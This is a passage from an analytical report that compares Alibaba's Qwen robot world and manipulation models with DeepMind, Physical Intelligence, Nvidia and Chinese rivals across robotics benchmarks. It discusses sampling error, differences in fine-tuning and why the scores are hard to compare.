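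| Veo 3 | 2.52 | 1.93 | 4.80 | 9.25 |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | 2.33 | 1.72 | 4.94 | 8.99 |
| Cosmos | 2.14 | 1.94 | 4.86 | 8.94 |
| Sora 2 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 4.84 | 8.93 |

Two closed models beat Qwen-RobotWorld, and one, Wan 2.6, is also made by Alibaba. Qwen-RobotWorld leads the open models, 0.05 points ahead of Cosmos. If the total scores of individual videos had a standard deviation of one point, the sampling error of the difference between two models would be about 0.08 points, so Qwen-RobotWorld and Cosmos would be effectively tied.

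The Qwen team highlights Qwen-RobotWorld's perfect scores in four of the five physics categories. Three of these, Newton's laws, fluids and gravity, barely separate the models, because every model in the table scored at least 0.98. The gaps are wider in the fourth, conservation of mass, where Qwen-RobotWorld scored 1.00, against 0.92 for Cosmos and 0.89 for Veo 3. This category matters because objects that vanish or multiply would make a video useless for training a robot. A model can also score well on physics by producing videos in which little happens, since these have few chances to break a physical law. Kling 2.6 scored full marks in all five categories but had the lowest instruction score, at 1.59.

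*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, lists human ratings as the grading method, while Chu and colleagues describe an AI judge trained for the purpose. Both accounts can be right if the judge was trained on human ratings.

### PBench

PBench, also from Nvidia, averages two scores. The domain score is based on Qwen2.5-VL's answers to questions about what happens in the video, in six areas including robots, driving and industry. The quality score combines eight automatic measures, such as sharpness, smooth motion and whether objects keep their appearance.

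Three closed models beat Qwen-RobotWorld's overall score of 0.804: Veo 3 with 0.827, Kling 2.6 with 0.821 and Sora 2 with 0.805. Among open models, it leads Cosmos by only 0.002. Its domain score of 0.857 ranks third of eleven, while its quality score of 0.751 ranks seventh. The Qwen team attributes the quality score to the lower resolution of its videos and argues that the resolution is good enough for controlling robots. This is plausible, but the team's report includes no test of it.

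The team also shows sample videos from RoboTwin-IF as evidence of zero-shot ability, but gives no score for them.

### Does better video help a robot?

In February 2026, *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues) scored videos from 14 world models on 16 measures. It compared the average score with human ratings and with how useful the models were in simulated RoboTwin tasks. The test did not include Qwen-RobotWorld, which was released four months later.

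The average video score correlated strongly with human ratings, at 0.825, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.600 with a model's usefulness for making training data and only 0.360 with its usefulness for planning.

For the training-data test, each world model generated 25 examples of a task. A second network worked out the movements in them, and the researchers trained π0.5 on the result. For the planning test, the world model predicted what should happen next, and a similar network converted the prediction into movements for the simulated robot.

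| World model | As training data: adjust bottle | As training data: ring bell | As planner: adjust bottle | As planner: ring bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45% | 71% | 20% | 21% |
| Wan 2.2 | 15% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| Vidar | 13% | 53% | 2% | 19% |
| RoboMaster | 7% | 68% | 8% | 20% |
| Genie Envisioner | 7% | 21% | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 1% | 35% | 1% | 35% |

Trained on real demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 77% of attempts with the bottle and 66% with the bell, compared with 2% and 5% without any training on these tasks. On the bell task, training on data from WoW and RoboMaster gave slightly better results than real demonstrations, but data from the other four models gave worse results. On the bottle task, data from all six gave much worse results than real demonstrations. As planners, all the world models performed far worse than π0.5.

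The correlations with usefulness are less certain than they look. If the correlation for planning is calculated from only the six models in these tests, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9, so there could be no link or a strong one. The correlation for human ratings is more certain because it can be calculated from all 14 models.

Veo 3.1 scored highest for following instructions (0.93) and for realistic contact between robot and objects (0.79), both graded by an AI model. But it scored 0.12 for matching the real arm's path, against 0.48 for a specialised model called CtrlWorld. CtrlWorld had an advantage in that comparison because it receives the robot's actual movement commands. Shang and colleagues also trained CtrlWorld further on RoboTwin, which they could not do with a closed model such as Veo.

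They also tried using world models to test control software. They ran five versions of π0.5 in CtrlWorld and in a version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 that accepts movement commands, then compared the results with those from the RoboTwin simulator. CtrlWorld's success rates correlated closely with the simulator's, and Cosmos's less closely. Both world models overestimated how well every version performed. A developer could therefore use CtrlWorld to choose between two versions, but not to estimate how often a robot would succeed.

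*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that accurate prediction can help. The network that produces movements succeeded in 66% of attempts with the bottle when it was given the true future images, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with the images in the wrong order. Much of the problem therefore lies in how inaccurate current predictions are.

The same researchers let a robot's control model practise by trial and error inside seven world models. Practice in the best of them raised success in the RoboTwin simulator from 44% to 75% for the bell and from 55% to 71% for the bottle. These figures are the best results reached during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. Practice in the simulator itself produced higher success rates, 87% for the bell and 79% for the bottle.

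Results on a physical two-armed robot were much worse. Jin and colleagues tested six world models, both as sources of training data and as planners, on pouring water and wiping a table. Fourteen of the 24 combinations of model, use and task never succeeded, and the best succeeded 50% of the time. The individual rates are rough because each combination had only 10 to 20 attempts, but the general failure is clear. Success in RoboTwin was only weakly related to success on the real robot.

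The four benchmarks the Qwen team chose can't show whether Qwen-RobotWorld would do better, because none of them turns a video into action. Jena and colleagues found only four that do among the 160 they examined, including WorldArena. They conclude that researchers can't yet say whether world models control robots better than VLAs that act directly, since hardly any tests compare the two under the same conditions.

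### Newer models and later rankings

Nvidia has since replaced the Cosmos models used in these comparisons. Its paper *Cosmos 3* (June 2026) describes a family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and robot movements. Nvidia released the weights and code for these models, whereas the Qwen-RobotWorld report doesn't link to weights or code for its model.

Nvidia tested Cosmos 3 on PAIBench-G, which covers the same six areas as PBench and likewise averages a quality score and a domain score. Scores on the two benchmarks are not interchangeable, since Wan 2.6 got 0.778 on PBench and 81.9 out of 100 on PAIBench-G. But the larger Cosmos 3 model beat the largest Cosmos-Predict 2.5 model by 1.7 points on PAIBench-G, while Qwen-RobotWorld beat the older Cosmos on PBench by the equivalent of 0.2 points, so Qwen-RobotWorld's lead might well disappear against Cosmos 3.

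Nvidia's results also put Cosmos 3 just ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 on PAIBench-G, and about two points ahead on RBench, which has 650 robot scenes. Cosmos 3's results are very different on WorldPhy, a benchmark that researchers at Zhejiang and Nanjing universities published in November.

| Model | PAIBench-G, from a starting image | RBench | WorldPhy (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | 82.7 to 82.8 | 58.1% to 58.4% | 4.93 |
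| Veo 3.1 | 82.6 | 56.3% | – |
| Wan 2.6 | 81.9 | 60.7% | – |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 81.7 | 46.0% | 5.47 |
| Wan 2.2 (A14B) | 81.3 | 50.7% | 6.26 |

The ranges for Cosmos 3 cover its two sizes. It beat Wan 2.2 and HunyuanVideo on both of Nvidia's tests but trailed them on WorldPhy, where it came eighth of 13 models. Kling 3.0 led that test with 6.60, followed by MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0.

Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because Nvidia had a language model rewrite every one in the detailed format Cosmos 3 was trained on. The tests also use different judges. Chu and colleagues trained theirs on more than 12,000 human ratings of robot videos, because a general AI model can easily miss brief errors in a small part of the picture.

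The judge gives one point for each of seven criteria. All 13 models did worst on the same two: whether objects move because something touches them, and whether they fall, rest and collide realistically. In one typical error, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty air. Cosmos 3 passed the contact test in 58% of cases. A near-perfect physics score on WorldModelBench, such as Qwen-RobotWorld's 4.94 out of 5, is therefore poor evidence that a model depicts grasps correctly.

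Neither Nvidia nor Chu and colleagues tested Qwen-RobotWorld, and no other outside laboratory appears to have published a score for it.

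## Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia

π0.5 appears more often than any other rival in Alibaba's manipulation tests. Physical Intelligence introduced it in April 2025, almost 14 months before Alibaba announced Qwen-Robot. Alibaba's tables include no later Physical Intelligence models and no Gemini Robotics model from Google DeepMind. They do include versions N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 of Nvidia's GR00T.

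Newer models existed on 16 June 2026. Physical Intelligence had published π0.7 two months earlier, and DeepMind had released Gemini Robotics 1.5 the previous September. DeepMind has since released Gemini Robotics 2, in July, and Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models through an online service in October.

### How Google DeepMind tests its models

DeepMind makes two kinds of robot model. Those called simply Gemini Robotics are VLAs. Those with ER in the name, for "embodied reasoning", use camera images to plan a task and judge whether each step has worked. An ER model outputs text, and a VLA controls the robot's movements. Alibaba divides the work similarly for searches, which Qwen3.6-Plus plans while Qwen-RobotNav steers the robot.

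*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes DeepMind's earlier VLA, which controls several types of robot and learns from their combined recordings through a technique called motion transfer. Qwen-RobotManip's 80-place format addresses the same problem of learning from different robots' recordings. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind launches Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 to meet precise physical AI demands* (2026) reported the 14 April release of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the DeepMind reasoning model available in June. The model's new skill was reading gauges, which Google says came out of work with the robot maker Boston Dynamics.

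The ER models are mostly evaluated on question-and-answer tests. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that ER 1.5, the version before ER 1.6, had the highest combined score on 15 academic benchmarks. None of the 15 is among the 21 that Alibaba used. The nearest is OpenEQA, from the same family of question-answering tests as HM-EQA but with different questions.

On 30 July 2026, six weeks after Alibaba's announcement, DeepMind replaced both models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that can make a humanoid robot walk, crouch and use its hands, whereas earlier versions had controlled only the upper body. It also introduced a reasoning model called ER 2 and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer.

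DeepMind published eleven success rates for the main VLA. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a single trained model controlled all three robot set-ups.

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
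| Apollo 2 humanoid with Inspire hands | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Dustpan task | 32% |
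| Two-armed Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Two-armed Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | Collect assorted tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| Two-armed Franka Duo with two-fingered grippers | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The SharpaWave hand results are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 attempts per task, or a multiple of 25. With 25 attempts, a score of 36% has a sampling error of 9.6 points, so the four tasks between 32% and 44% are too close to rank. The 56-point gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is about five times its sampling error. A plausible explanation, from Utomo (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-service AI, is that unscrewing tolerates a loose grip, while screwing in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns.

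DeepMind's figures are not directly comparable with Alibaba's, because the tasks, robots, objects and scoring rules differ. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 74.2% on what DeepMind calls general pick and place, while Qwen-RobotManip averaged 63.3% on the twelve RoboChallenge tasks that the Qwen team classes as pick and place. Those twelve include sorting electronic products and clearing a dining table, and the 11-point gap could come entirely from DeepMind's tasks being easier. Humanoid Guide notes that DeepMind's release contains no independent test results.

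### Tests of DeepMind's planner and on-device model

ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Hansen and Xu (2026) report the company's test results in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. In the progress test, the model watches a video of a task and places each frame in one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time. Guessing would give about 20% if the bands were equally common. In another test, the model had to find the moment when an important event occurred, such as a cup becoming full. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

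Utomo transcribed more of the results from DeepMind's charts:

| Test | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Best model from OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA, questions about physical scenes | 72.5% | 78.5% | 67.2% (Opus 5) |
| Progress through a task | 42.7% | 57.4% | 46.2% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| Detecting success from video | 76.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% (Opus 5) |
| Reading instruments | 52.8% | 65.7% | 61.5% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
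| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% (Opus 5) |
| Noticing people within a metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 83.4% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |

No Qwen model appears in this comparison, so the omission is mutual. DeepMind created ERQA, which gives it the same kind of home advantage that Alibaba has on RoboTwin-IF. The improvement in safety is the largest in the table, but it partly makes up for the poor result of ER 1.6, a model made for robots that followed safety instructions only about half as often as the general-purpose models did.

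DeepMind also kept the planner the same and varied what carried out the plan, an experiment missing from Alibaba's navigation tests. ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely, 60.0% with a VLA on a real robot, and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. ER 1.6 scored 63.6%, 48.6% and 37.4% in the same settings. The better planner therefore helped in all three cases, but ER 2 still scored 14 points lower with a VLA on a real robot than with a human operator.

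The smaller VLA has the results closest in purpose to Alibaba's tests of transfer between robots. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), reports tests on two robots that the model had not seen in its main training. The researchers gave it increasing amounts of practice data for each task:

| Robot | Earlier version, least to most data | On-Device 2, least to most data |
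|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

Parada says that a new two-armed robot typically needs fewer than 200 examples, which is similar to the 130 demonstrations in Alibaba's ARX trial. RoboTwin-XE is a harder test because it allows no demonstrations on the new arm. The model card lists tasks unlike those in training as a weakness of On-Device 2, and Alibaba reports its widest margins under those conditions. A shared test of such tasks would be particularly informative, but none exists.

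Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA and says it improves dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also lists faster learning as an aim. The July success rates therefore come from the previous version.

### Physical Intelligence after π0.5

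A success rate says nothing about speed, which matters a great deal to anyone paying for a robot. Several of Physical Intelligence's projects since π0.5 have aimed at throughput, the amount of work finished per hour. If a robot succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts and an average attempt takes *T* seconds, its throughput is

successes per hour = 3,600 × *p* / *T*

Every manipulation benchmark in Alibaba's report scores completed tasks or steps, not the number finished per hour. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 60 seconds per attempt would therefore outscore one that succeeds 80% of the time and takes 40 seconds, even though the first finishes 54 items an hour and the second finishes 72.

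Physical Intelligence released π*0.6 on 17 November 2025. The company says it raises success rate and throughput through reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error instead of only copying demonstrations. In March 2026 the company published a faster version of this idea for precise tasks, which needs only a few hours of data. The same month it added a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes.

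Figures from commercial trials are scarcer. Physical Intelligence (2026) argues that robot builders should be able to use a ready-made model, as app developers already do with language models. According to Robohorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), the company's partners tried this with π0.6. A laundry robot from Weave Robotics ran without human help 92% of the time, and a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour.

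Neither figure is a success rate. At 92% autonomy, a person would have to take over for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the figure does not show how well the robot folded laundry on its own. The packing rate would be more informative alongside a human packer's rate for the same job. Still, these trials come closer to commercial use than any of Alibaba's tests, which gave physical robots at most ten attempts per task.

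The newest model the company had named by late October was π0.7, from 16 April 2026. It combines Gemma3, a four-billion-parameter language model from Google, with an 860-million-parameter network for movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Qwen-RobotManip has a similar design and also starts from a model with about four billion parameters, so size would explain little of any difference in their scores if both were run on the same test.

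Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matched the company's own fine-tuned specialist models on a range of delicate tasks. The model also got a robot to fold laundry, although the training data contained no laundry folding by that robot. RoboTwin-XE measures the same ability, but folding cloth on one real robot is too different from doing tabletop tasks on three simulated arms for the results to be ranked.

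Physical Intelligence's charts for π0.7 are also hard to compare with anyone else's. Utomo found that they show success relative to a specialist trained by reinforcement learning. A score equal to the specialist's could mean a success rate of 95% or 50%, depending on how good the specialist was.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect results. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, relays a TechCrunch report that π0.7's success rate at cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of work on the prompt. The source is weak, but the effect is plausible because Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 to respond to detailed context in its prompt. A rival laboratory that tested the model with a one-line instruction might get a success rate closer to 5%.

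### What the GR00T scores show

Nvidia publishes the weights of its GR00T models, so other laboratories can fine-tune and test them without its help. Because GR00T N1.7 did badly on Clean2Rand even in plain scenes, the share of its plain-scene score that each model kept is a better guide to how well it copes with change:

| What changed | StarVLA | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
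| Lighting | 88% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Background | 47% | 93% | 92% | 102% |
| Table height | 83% | 89% | 92% | 97% |
| Clutter | 42% | 62% | 79% | 84% |
| All four | 18% | 47% | 66% | 86% |

These shares come from the scores in the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, with joint control for Qwen. When only the lighting, background or table height changed, GR00T N1.7 kept about as much of its score as π0.5. Clutter lowered its score much more. StarVLA, which had no large-scale robot training, lost over half its score when the background changed. GR00T's training therefore seems to have made it fairly robust, even though it never learned these tasks well. The shares may somewhat overstate GR00T's robustness, since the tasks it could do in plain scenes were probably the easiest.

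GR00T N1.6 scored slightly lower than N1.5 on RoboCasa365, and the whole difference came from multi-step tasks. On the multi-step tasks that also appear in training, the gap was more than three times its sampling error. Since a newer version doesn't always score higher on a given test, N1.7's result on RoboCasa365 can't be predicted from those of N1.5 and N1.6.

Both of these versions beat π0.5 on RoboCasa365, but π0.5 beat N1.7 by a wide margin on Clean2Rand. The two tests use different robots and different GR00T versions, and either difference could explain the change of order, as could the fine-tuning.

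Outside the GR00T family, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 models also handle robot movements.

### Do the rival scores hold up?

Outside measurements of π0.5 differ most clearly from Alibaba's table on EBench, where the benchmark's makers report two scores, both higher than the one Alibaba lists for the model. Differences in fine-tuning can easily produce such gaps, as they did between the two versions of π0.5 on RoboChallenge.

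Alibaba's own run appears to be the only measurement of GR00T N1.7 on Clean2Rand. *LIBERO-MOR* also found weaknesses in the model, but by moving the camera, which Clean2Rand keeps still, so it doesn't confirm the size of Alibaba's lead.

### Where the models have met on physical robots

RoboChallenge remains the best independent comparison that includes Qwen-RobotManip, a Physical Intelligence model and a GR00T entry. The results for each type of robot show more than the overall averages do:

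| Robot | Attempts per model | Qwen-RobotManip | π0.5 | GR00T-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX5 | 110 | 51 | 14 | 18 |
| ALOHA | 110 | 46 | 25 | 13 |
| UR5 | 60 | 31 | 12 | 10 |
| Franka | 20 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 300 | 135 | 53 | 46 |

Qwen-RobotManip had the most successes on all four robots. π0.5 and GR00T-MULTI were close overall, but π0.5 did better by 10.9 points on the two-armed ALOHA, a little over twice the sampling error. It stacked bowls there in eight of ten attempts, against four for GR00T-MULTI. With the ARX5, GR00T-MULTI put shoes on a rack in four of ten attempts, a task that π0.5 never completed. Like the overall scores, these results don't show what Physical Intelligence or Nvidia could have achieved with its own model.

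RoboArena, which pools results from many testers, ranks models by how often they win comparisons against other models. A win rate depends on the opponents, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate such as Qwen-RobotManip's 45%. A model that fails most tasks can still have a high win rate if its opponents fail more often.

Statisticians often turn such results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s*. The chance that A beats B is then

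*s*(A) / ( *s*(A) + *s*(B) )

If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A is three times as strong. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A is nine times as strong as C and should beat it in 90% of comparisons, even if the two have never been compared directly. The method is attractive for robot models because no laboratory has to run every rival. But a false result for one model also changes the estimated strength of every model connected to it.

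The dispute over Spirit AI's entry in June 2026 shows how serious this can be. Spirit's model won 97% of its comparisons in one new account's records but none of the 21 in Nvidia's. Chance can't explain that gap, since even a model with a 13% win rate would lose 21 in a row only about one time in twenty. Stronger opponents or harder tasks might explain part of it. Nvidia wasn't a neutral tester either, because it makes competing models.

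Alibaba's technical report gives no RoboArena result for Qwen-RobotManip, so RoboArena offers no evidence of how the model compares with π0.5, GR00T or their successors.

### Why closed models are missing

Most of Alibaba's manipulation tests require fine-tuning, and an outside laboratory can fine-tune a model only if it has the weights or the maker provides a training service. Outside laboratories can get the weights for π0 and π0.5. These two models often serve as strong baselines in research papers and simulated benchmarks, according to 钛媒体's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, an article on Physical Intelligence's business. Their availability is probably a large part of the reason. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) links to public code for π0 and π0.5 but offers the company's latest models through its own servers.

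That service opened as a beta on 13 October 2026, four months too late for Alibaba's report. Customers upload recordings from their robots, start a fine-tuning run on the company's computers and then send camera images to the finished model over the internet. In principle, a laboratory with access could now upload the standard LIBERO demonstrations and connect the simulator to the service. It would face several difficulties:

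- The company says it can update the underlying models rapidly, so a laboratory that repeated the test a month later might be testing a different model.
- The laboratory could not retrain the model without its robot data, which was the experiment that gave the clearest evidence about Qwen-RobotManip's own training.
- LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 cases. If each took 30 requests, one full test would need about 300,000.

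DeepMind's models are even harder to include. Only early-access partners could use the Gemini Robotics 2 VLA when it came out, and only trusted testers could use the on-device version. Any developer can use ER 2, but it produces text, so it needs a VLA to move a robot arm. A LIBERO test would therefore measure both models together. ER 2 would fit better in HM-EQA or EXPRESS-Bench, where it could replace Qwen3.6-Plus as the planner.

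These obstacles are unrelated to a model's quality, so a missing score is not evidence for or against it. If Qwen-RobotManip ranks first among the models tested and two others were never tested, its true rank could be first, second or third. Alibaba's reported results don't support Alibaba Cloud's statement that the model "substantially outperforms all previous models", because they include no test against Gemini Robotics 1.5 or π0.7, both of which came earlier. DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have no better basis for claiming a lead over Qwen.

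The last column gives the rival's score, followed by the score of Qwen-RobotManip's base model. The RoboTwin-XE scores are for each model's better control method.

| Model | Date | Openness | Tests shared with Qwen | Scores, rival against Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | Closed | None known | – |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 14 April 2026 | Online access | None known | – |
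| Gemini Robotics 2 | 30 July 2026 | Early-access partners | None known | – |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 30 July 2026 | Online access | None known | – |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | 30 July 2026 | Trusted testers | None known | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 10 November 2026 | No open weights known | None known | – |
| π0.5 | 22 April 2025 | Open weights | LIBERO-Plus | 84.4 against 89.0 |
| | | | Clean2Rand Hard | 47.9 against 62.6 |
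| | | | RoboCasa365 | 16.9 against 35.9 |
| | | | EBench | 27.1 against 45.6 |
| | | | RoboTwin-IF | 49.6 against 72.2 |
| | | | RoboTwin-XE | 9.2 against 23.9 |
| | | | RoboChallenge, generalist | 17.67 against 45 |
| π*0.6 | 17 November 2025 | No open weights known | None known | – |
| π0.7 | 16 April 2026 | No open weights known | None known | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | Before June 2026 | Open weights | RoboCasa365 | 23.9 against 35.9 |
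| GR00T N1.6 | Before June 2026 | Open weights | RoboCasa365 | 21.9 against 35.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | By June 2026 | Open weights | Clean2Rand Hard | 20.7 against 62.6 |
| | | | RoboTwin-IF | 16.6 against 72.2 |

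## Chinese labs' models on the same tests

Chinese laboratories publish more scores on the benchmarks Alibaba uses than Google DeepMind or Physical Intelligence do, and several release their models' weights. In June 2026, Qwen-RobotManip beat or tied with every Chinese rival in Alibaba's simulated tests. By November, other models had overtaken it on LIBERO-Plus, RoboTwin and RoboCasa365, including two from another part of Alibaba.

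### The five rivals in Alibaba's tables

| Model | Maker | Published | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Tsinghua University and others | 2025 | 0.9 billion | Open |
| DM0 | Dexmal | By February 2026 | – | Open |
| ABot-M0 | Amap | 11 February 2026 | 5.6 billion | Open |
| InternVLA-A1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | By June 2026 | 2 or 3 billion | Open |
| Being-H0.7 | BeingBeyond, a Beijing start-up | By June 2026 | At least 3 billion | Unclear |

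ABot-M0 is a rival to Qwen-Robot from within Alibaba. *ABot-M0* (2026) lists AMAP CV Lab as its author and expands the model's name as "Amap VLA Foundation Model". Amap is Alibaba's mapping company. The model starts from Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team's image-and-language model, and its robot training data comes from six public collections with more than 9,500 hours of recordings.

ABot-M0's movement network predicts the finished movement, while Qwen-RobotManip's predicts the direction from random numbers to the right movement. Amap reasons that successful movements are smooth and obey physics, which makes them easier to learn than anything that contains noise. As evidence, it cites a LIBERO-Plus test in which the team lengthened each chunk of movements from 8 steps to 30. ABot-M0's score fell by 8.2 points, and that of a similar network trained the usual way fell by 23.6.

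InternVLA-A1 and X-VLA appear in Alibaba's tables only on EBench, where each scored about half as much as Qwen-RobotManip. Shanghai AI Laboratory made both EBench and InternVLA-A1, so the benchmark does not seem to favour its maker's model. X-VLA does much better on LIBERO, where it scores 98.1% with less than a fifth of Qwen-RobotManip's parameters.

DM0 appears only on RoboChallenge. For Being-H0.7, Marrie and colleagues recalculated the LIBERO-Plus total and got 84.0%, slightly below the 84.8% in Alibaba's table.

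### Two RoboTwin scores that should not be compared

ABot-M0 has two published scores for RoboTwin's altered scenes, 85.1% and 36.0%. The model design and the kind of test conditions were the same, but the fine-tuning differed.

Amap obtained the 85.1% after fine-tuning the model on 27,500 demonstrations, with 50 in plain scenes and 500 in altered ones for each of 50 tasks. The Qwen team obtained the 36.0% after fine-tuning it only on plain scenes, as its Clean2Rand procedure requires, which would be 2,500 demonstrations at the usual 50 per task.

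Suppose a reader looks up ABot-M0's result in its own paper and Qwen-RobotManip's in Alibaba's Clean2Rand table. ABot-M0 seems to lead by 22.5 points, 85.1% to 62.6%. With matching fine-tuning, the order reverses:

| Fine-tuning data | ABot-M0, altered scenes | Qwen-RobotManip, altered scenes | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and altered scenes | 85.1% | 92.5% | 7.4 points |
| Plain scenes only | 36.0% | 62.6% | 26.6 points |

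ABot-M0's score fell from 86.1% to 70.7% even in plain scenes, which both versions were trained on. Unfamiliar scenery therefore does not explain all of its drop, and part probably comes from training on far fewer demonstrations.

Scores can differ even when the stated fine-tuning data is the same. *ABot-M0* lists π0.5 at 43.8% in altered scenes, a figure taken from the paper on another model, Motus. Alibaba lists π0.5 at 76.8%. ABot-M0 therefore leads π0.5 by 41 points using the first figure, or by 8 using the second.

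### Strong models that the tables leave out

The next table adds Chinese models that Alibaba did not include and some released later. It also includes CogACT2, which Microsoft Research Asia developed with Peking University, Tsinghua University and a technology institute in Ningbo. The RoboTwin cells list the success rate in plain scenes first, then in altered ones.

| Model and maker | Published | Parameters (billions) | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin | RoboTwin-Clean2Rand | RoboCasa365 |
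|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning data* | | | *LIBERO* | *LIBERO* | *Plain and altered scenes* | *Plain scenes only* | *Human demonstrations of 300 tasks* |
| X-VLA (Tsinghua and others) | 2025 | 0.9 | 98.1 | – | 72.8 / 72.8 | 68.0 / 20.9 | – |
| LingBot-VLA (Ant Group) | Jan 2026 | 4.2 | – | – | 88.6 / 86.7 | – | – |
| LingBot-VA (Ant Group) | Jan 2026 | 5.5 | 98.5 | 73.6 | 92.9 / 91.5 | – | – |
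| ABot-M0 (Amap) | Feb 2026 | 5.6 | 98.6 | 80.5 | 86.1 / 85.1 | 70.7 / 36.0 | – |
| Being-H0.7 (BeingBeyond) | By June 2026 | 3 or more | 99.2 | 84.0 | 90.2 / 89.6 | – | – |
| **Qwen-RobotManip** | June 2026 | 4.9 | 99.1 | 89.0 | 93.4 / 92.5 | 73.2 / 62.6 | 35.9 |
| **Qwen-RobotManip-Context** | June 2026 | 4.9 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 93.7 / 94.0 | 84.7 / 69.4 | 33.8 |
| ACoT-VLA (AgiBot and Beihang University) | By July 2026 | 3.8 | 98.5 | 86.6 | – | – | – |
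| ABot-M0.5 (Amap) | By July 2026 | 5.0 | 99.4 | 83.7 | 94.0 / 94.2 | – | 40.4 |
| ABot-M0.6 (Amap) | By July 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 46.6 |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5 (Tencent) | By July 2026 | 4.5 | – | – | 90.9 / 90.1 | – | – |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (Xiaomi) | July 2026 | 5.1 | – | – | – | – | 57.4 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | By Oct 2026 | 2.7 | 98.9 | 84.8 | 93.3 / 93.0 | – | – |
| GigaBrain-0.7 (GigaAI) | By Nov 2026 | 3.5 | – | – | – | 66.8 / 67.9 | – |
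| LingBot-VA 2.0 (Ant Group) | By Nov 2026 | 13.6 | – | – | 93.8 / 93.4 | – | – |
| InternW0-Δ (Intern family) | By Nov 2026 | 8.6 | – | 92.8 | – | 90.0 / 71.9 | – |
| CogACT2 (Microsoft Research Asia and others) | Nov 2026 | 2.4 | 99.4 | 94.6 | 95.9 / 94.8 | 90.4 / 74.0 | – |

"By" before a month means that another laboratory's paper had already cited the model by then. Most of the scores are the makers' own, but many come second-hand from comparison tables in *CogACT2* and in the paper by Marrie and colleagues. Alibaba measured ABot-M0's Clean2Rand score. The LIBERO-Plus totals for Being-H0.7 and ABot-M0.5 were recalculated.

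LingBot-VA is the most important model left out of the June comparison. It comes from Ant Group, the payments company in which Alibaba holds a large stake, and it predates Qwen-RobotManip by about five months. The Context variant leads LingBot-VA on RoboTwin by 0.8 points in plain scenes and 2.5 in altered ones, smaller margins than it has over Being-H0.7. The base model leads LingBot-VA by 0.5 and 1.0 points, both less than two standard errors, assuming the usual 100 attempts per task.

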